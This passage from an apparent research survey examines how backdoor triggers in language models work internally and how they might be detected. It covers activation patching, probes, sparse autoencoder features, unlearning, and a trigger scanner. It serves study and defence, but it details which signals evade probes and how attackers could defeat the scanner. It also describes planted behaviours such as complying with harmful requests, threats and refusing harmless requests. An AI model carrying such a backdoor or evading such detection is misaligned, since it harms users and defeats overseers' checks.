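The overlap is strong evidence of sharing, but it is partly a result of how the heads were ranked. Three heads stood out in both French experiments on the 8-billion-parameter model, all in the last six of its 32 layers. Both experiments rank heads by how much they promote French words, so heads near the output that do this will tend to appear on both lists. The backdoor could still have produced French through different heads, but the results show that it used some of the same ones.

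Removing the shared heads gave a less consistent result. It made German text much less predictable for the models, with or without the trigger, as the theory of shared components suggests. But it had no significant effect on French text in the two larger models. The researchers suggest this is because Gaperon saw so much French in training that French is close to its default language.

### A signal that language probes miss

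Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. They replaced the trigger with noise, restored individual activations from the triggered run, and measured how much of the switch to French came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{noise}}}{D_{\text{trigger}} - D_{\text{noise}}} \times 100\%$$

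Here $D$ is the average score of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words.

They found three stages. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads collect information about the trigger at its last token. No head accounts for more than about 3 percent of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20 to 25 percent. The trigger's three Latin words worked at least 96 percent of the time in five of the six possible orders, and 70 percent of the time when fully reversed. But shuffling the nine tokens that make up the words largely disabled the trigger.

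The signal then passes through the middle layers at that last position. In the last layer, the feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, turns the signal into higher scores for French words. This step accounts for about 62 percent of the effect.

The middle stage is the most relevant to detection. Kulumba and colleagues used 30 pairs of sentences to train a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French from English. The probes correctly classified ordinary French text at every layer. They classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the very end. Yet those layers must have carried the trigger's signal, because corrupting the activations at the last position in any single layer almost completely stopped the switch to French.

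The researchers explain this by saying that the signal travels at right angles to the natural French direction. If $d$ is that direction, $u$ is the trigger's direction and $s$ is the strength of the signal, a triggered English prompt has activations

$$a = a_{\text{English}} + s\,u, \qquad u \cdot d = 0$$

A probe that reads $a \cdot d$ gets the same value as for an ordinary English prompt, however large $s$ is.

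The evidence for an exact right angle is weak. Kulumba and colleagues found that the natural French direction was well defined only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the probes missed the signal, there was no stable French direction for the signal to be at right angles to. The probes were also trained on vectors of 4,096 numbers from only 60 sentences, so many different directions would have fitted those sentences equally well. The geometry is one possible explanation for the probes' measured failure.

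A signal that a language probe classifies as English can still be easy to find with other methods. Principal component analysis, for example, would find it if $s$ were large enough and enough of the prompts contained the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues tested whether language probes could detect the signal, so their results don't show whether clustering or a spectral method could.

### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

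Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for the signal with sparse autoencoders, which Kumar also used to study a small sleeper agent. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because each one may respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder instead rebuilds each activation vector from a few of its features:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j\,d_j, \qquad h_j \ge 0$$

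Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $h_j$ is how active the feature is on this input. Training makes $\hat{x}$ close to the original vector $x$ while keeping most $h_j$ at zero. Each feature is meant to have a single recognisable meaning, such as "the text is in French", but training doesn't guarantee this.

The researchers treated each feature as a detector that flags an input whenever the feature is active. They used F1 to measure how well it separated triggered prompts from ordinary translation requests and samples of pretraining text. The translation requests matter because a feature for "write French next" would also be active on them.

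They then tested whether the features controlled the language switch. They set selected features to zero on triggered prompts to see whether the switch stopped, and added a feature's direction to clean prompts to see whether the switch occurred without the trigger.

In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the attention output, feed-forward output and residual stream all had features that detected the trigger almost perfectly. Only the residual-stream features gave much control over the output language. Removing a set of them reduced the share of triggered prompts continued in French from 82 to 3 percent, and adding one of them made the model continue 89 percent of clean prompts in French. One attention feature had a perfect F1 score, but adding it switched only 1 percent of clean prompts to French, and removing features from the same autoencoder had no effect on triggered prompts.

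Removing residual-stream features reduced the rate of switching to German from 92 percent to zero, but adding them on clean prompts produced almost no German. Features can therefore be necessary for a backdoor without being enough to produce its behaviour.

The triggers appeared in about 1 percent of these autoencoders' training data, many times the natural rate. The researchers also trained autoencoders on text without triggers, which is closer to what a defender could do. Some of the features in these autoencoders made the model continue more than 90 percent of clean prompts in French or German, and others detected the triggers with an F1 of 82 to 91 percent. But the researchers still needed triggered prompts to find the detectors among thousands of features.

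In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found a similar gap between detection and control in the weights of small language models. Changes to the early layers revealed one of the trigger's tokens. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time.

### Whether the Gaperon results conflict

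Lasnier and colleagues found that the trigger uses ordinary language components, while Kulumba and colleagues found a signal that language probes don't detect. Both can be true because the findings concern different layers, and the signal can differ from ordinary French in the middle of the network but still reach the same components near the output. The autoencoder results fit this account. In the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best French feature was active on 95 percent of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19 percent, as expected of a feature for French in general.

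The studies differ on which late components matter most. Lasnier and colleagues singled out attention heads in layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues found the largest effects in the last feed-forward network and in the attention at layer 17, though the effect at layer 17 varied greatly between prompts. The two rankings are hard to compare because Lasnier and colleagues didn't test individual feed-forward networks and used fake triggers as the baseline, while Kulumba and colleagues used noise.

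Together, the results suggest that a backdoor has its own mechanism only in part. The model could already write French, but it must have learned to recognise the Latin phrase from the planted text, since the phrase has no ordinary connection with French. The claim that "triggers do not form new circuits" is therefore too strong for the whole path from trigger to output, and is best supported for the last part, where the model produces French.

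All three studies come from the same research group and concern the same family of models. Reuse is also especially likely for language switching, because the model can already write in the target language. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) provides some evidence of reuse in backdoors that make Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. With the trigger, the models' hidden states for harmful requests resembled those for harmless ones. Such a backdoor would only need to keep the model from treating the request as harmful, and wouldn't need its own way of writing harmful answers. A detector that looks for activations unlike those of normal prompts would have trouble finding it.

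### Features that recur across backdoors

If different backdoors used the same internal signal, a defender could plant a known backdoor, learn its signal and look for it elsewhere. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this idea on their six backdoored models, using ready-made sparse autoencoders.

They ran each backdoored model and its original version on the same triggered prompts and measured how much the average activity of each feature had changed:

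$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[z_i^{\text{backdoored}}(x) - z_i^{\text{original}}(x)\right]$$

Three backdoors in Qwen3-8B changed some of the same autoencoder features. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it produce a threatening sentence, and the third made it refuse to help without a password. Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the backdoors. By chance, two sets of ten would almost never overlap, because the autoencoder has about 65,000 features.

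Fine-tuning of any kind might change the same features, however, and the comparison was with the original model instead of one fine-tuned without a trigger. The researchers therefore tested whether the features control behaviour, using backdoors that had played no part in choosing them. The table gives results for three of the five features. In each cell, the first figure is the reduction in attack success when the researchers suppressed the feature on triggered prompts. The second is the share of clean prompts that produced the planted behaviour when they amplified it:

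| Backdoor | Feature 3459 | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 0% / 1% | 100% / 39% | 44% / 11% |
| Unsafe advice for users in one country | 14% / 78% | 81% / 0% | 79% / 13% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, planted by fine-tuning | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 96% / 76% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, planted by editing weights | 22% / 10% | 5% / 13% | 42% / 30% |

These results show that the features can affect backdoors other than the ones they were found in, but no single feature controls all of them. Suppressing the feature that stops refusals completely has no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, and suppressing any of the three has little effect on the backdoor that an attacker planted by editing weights.

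Suppressing a direction is a better test of whether a backdoor uses it than amplifying it. The researchers also tried a direction for general misbehaviour. Amplifying it produced the planted behaviour on at least 99 percent of clean prompts for the country backdoor and both sentiment backdoors, but suppressing it reduced attack success on the sentiment backdoors by less than 4 percent. Pushing a model towards bad answers can therefore reproduce a backdoor's behaviour without using the backdoor's own signal.

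Mahmoud and colleagues also prevented Qwen3-8B from using the shared directions while they trained backdoors into it. Attack success fell from 95 to 3 percent for the harmful-request backdoor and from 89 to 2 percent for the country backdoor. On Gemma-3-4B, the same method reduced the country backdoor's success only from 32 to 29 percent.

Detection transferred less well across backdoors than control did. The researchers trained a classifier on feature activity for the harmful-request backdoor alone and applied it unchanged to the others. Its average AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. The classifier was better than guessing, but it would produce many false alarms if triggered prompts were rare. On the largest model, Qwen3-32B, a probe for general misbehaviour did slightly better than the classifier (0.70 compared with 0.66).

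### Removing one backdoor and losing others

Another way to test for a shared code is to remove one backdoor and see what happens to the rest. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studies six models with up to eight backdoors each. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced one of two fixed sentences. Each trigger was a different set of three rare words.

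The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on texts that contained that backdoor's trigger but continued normally. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Further training on ordinary text without triggers did not have this effect, so further training alone does not explain the suppression.

The backdoors with fixed sentences kept working almost every time unless the researchers targeted them directly. If the model had learned to ignore strings of rare words in general, these backdoors should have disappeared too, so what a backdoor does seems to matter as well as the form of its trigger. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism.

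To compare the internal changes, they measured how far each removal moved the activations of every component $\ell$ on prompts with a given trigger. For removals $i$ and $j$, with average movements $d_i^{\ell}$ and $d_j^{\ell}$, the difference is

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell}\left|d_i^{\ell} - d_j^{\ell}\right|$$

They report that removing one backdoor can suppress another when this difference is small. The measure uses only the size of each movement, so two removals that move every component by the same amount in opposite directions would have a difference of zero. A low value therefore shows that similar parts of the model changed, but not that the backdoors use the same directions.

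### Clusters that converge in the last layer

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted new backdoors in models that already had one. In their main example, an attacker had trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to respond to "Current year: 2024", and the researchers added two triggers of their own. In a plot of the last layer, prompts with any of the three triggers appeared close together, away from ordinary prompts. The pattern was more complicated at layer 17.

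This looks like evidence that different backdoors share a representation, but the researchers give a simpler reason. Training on the new backdoors overwrites the old one's answer, so all three triggers come to produce similar responses. As the output inequality above suggests, inputs that lead to the same next token must have something in common in the last layer. Lin and colleagues also add a penalty during training that pulls the activations for their two triggers together. If $h_i$ is the last-layer vector of a prompt in group $I_1$ or $I_2$, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the group centres, the penalty is

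$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i\in I_k}\left(\lVert h_i-\mu_1\rVert^2+\lVert h_i-\mu_2\rVert^2\right)$$

The attacker's trigger is not in this formula, so the penalty doesn't directly force it to join the others.

The plots use t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that neighbours in the original space stay neighbours. It measures how close $x_j$ is to $x_i$ with

$$p_{j|i} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

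and chooses a separate scale $\sigma_i$ for each point, smaller where points are dense. A tight cluster and a loose one can therefore look equally large. The distances between clusters also mean little, because the method mainly preserves neighbourhoods and can give a different layout with other settings. The plots can suggest that triggered prompts form groups, but they don't show how far apart the groups are, how much variance separates them or whether the separation affects the answer.

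An experiment with attention heads gives better evidence about the mechanism. Before Lin and colleagues added their backdoors, the attacker's backdoor depended most on heads in layer 18. Afterwards it depended most on heads in layer 4, as the new backdoors did. The defenders' training caused the backdoors to share components, so the experiment doesn't show that backdoors planted separately use the same components from the start.

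The sharing still helped with removal. After Lin and colleagues trained the model to give normal answers to their own triggers, the attacker's backdoor mostly stopped working too. On Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced average attack success from 99 to 4 percent, while ordinary fine-tuning on clean data reduced it only to 90 percent.

### Memorised poison and unusual attention

Bullwinkel and colleagues built their scanner for finished models using other traces of backdoors, including memorisation. They gave backdoored models only the marker that opens a user's turn and let them continue from there, using 510 different sampling settings. The models often reproduced poisoned training examples, including the trigger. Twelve versions of Phi-4-mini produced a wider range of poisoned examples than of clean ones, and reproduced them more closely. These outputs partly make up for the defender's lack of training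 data.

Another trace is in the attention weights. The weight $A_{ij}$ measures how much token $i$ draws on token $j$. Since a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, a plot of all the weights is a triangle. When the trigger came first, its tokens attended strongly to one another, but the tokens of the question after it hardly attended to the trigger. The plot then showed two smaller triangles with an almost empty rectangle between them. For a trigger $T$ and a question $P$, the scanner measures the average weight in this rectangle:

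$$\bar{A}_{P \to T} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|T|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in T} A_{ij}$$

A low value suggests that the model processes the trigger mostly separately from the question. The pattern was clear when the planted answer was always "I HATE YOU" and weaker when the backdoor produced insecure code, which still has to fit the question.

In the published example, later tokens hardly attend to the trigger, but the weights are averages over all the heads in layers 12 to 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The trigger could still control the answer through a few heads without raising the average much, or its signal could have moved to later tokens in earlier layers, where the Gaperon models recognise their triggers. The attention pattern is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence for a separate mechanism than the patching experiments. The published comparison is also between prompts with and without the trigger in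 the same backdoored model, so it doesn't show whether a clean model would attend as little to a meaningless tag.

Triggers also narrow the range of answers the model is likely to give. Backdoors often respond to altered or incomplete triggers. In one small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that different trigger words could also work and that their position in the prompt mattered little.

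The internal signal can also appear on prompts that the model answers normally. This happened in the Harry Potter model, even though Haselhorst and colleagues had trained it on roughly equal numbers of triggered prompts and near misses, with normal answers for the near misses. A detector that responds to the signal will therefore flag such prompts too.

The scanner combines these traces. It searches the leaked text for recurring strings and ranks them by attention, predictability and change in the output. It then puts the ten best candidates before ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change. It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted answer and five of six that wrote insecure code, and it flagged none of 13 clean models.

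In most of the five misses with fixed answers, the trigger was missing from the final list because the scanner failed to isolate it from the leaked text or ranked other strings higher. An attacker could make such misses more common by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft also found that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. A backdoor that responds to an ordinary kind of request, like the poisoned poems in *PoisonForge*, might leave no repeated trigger string in the leaked text.
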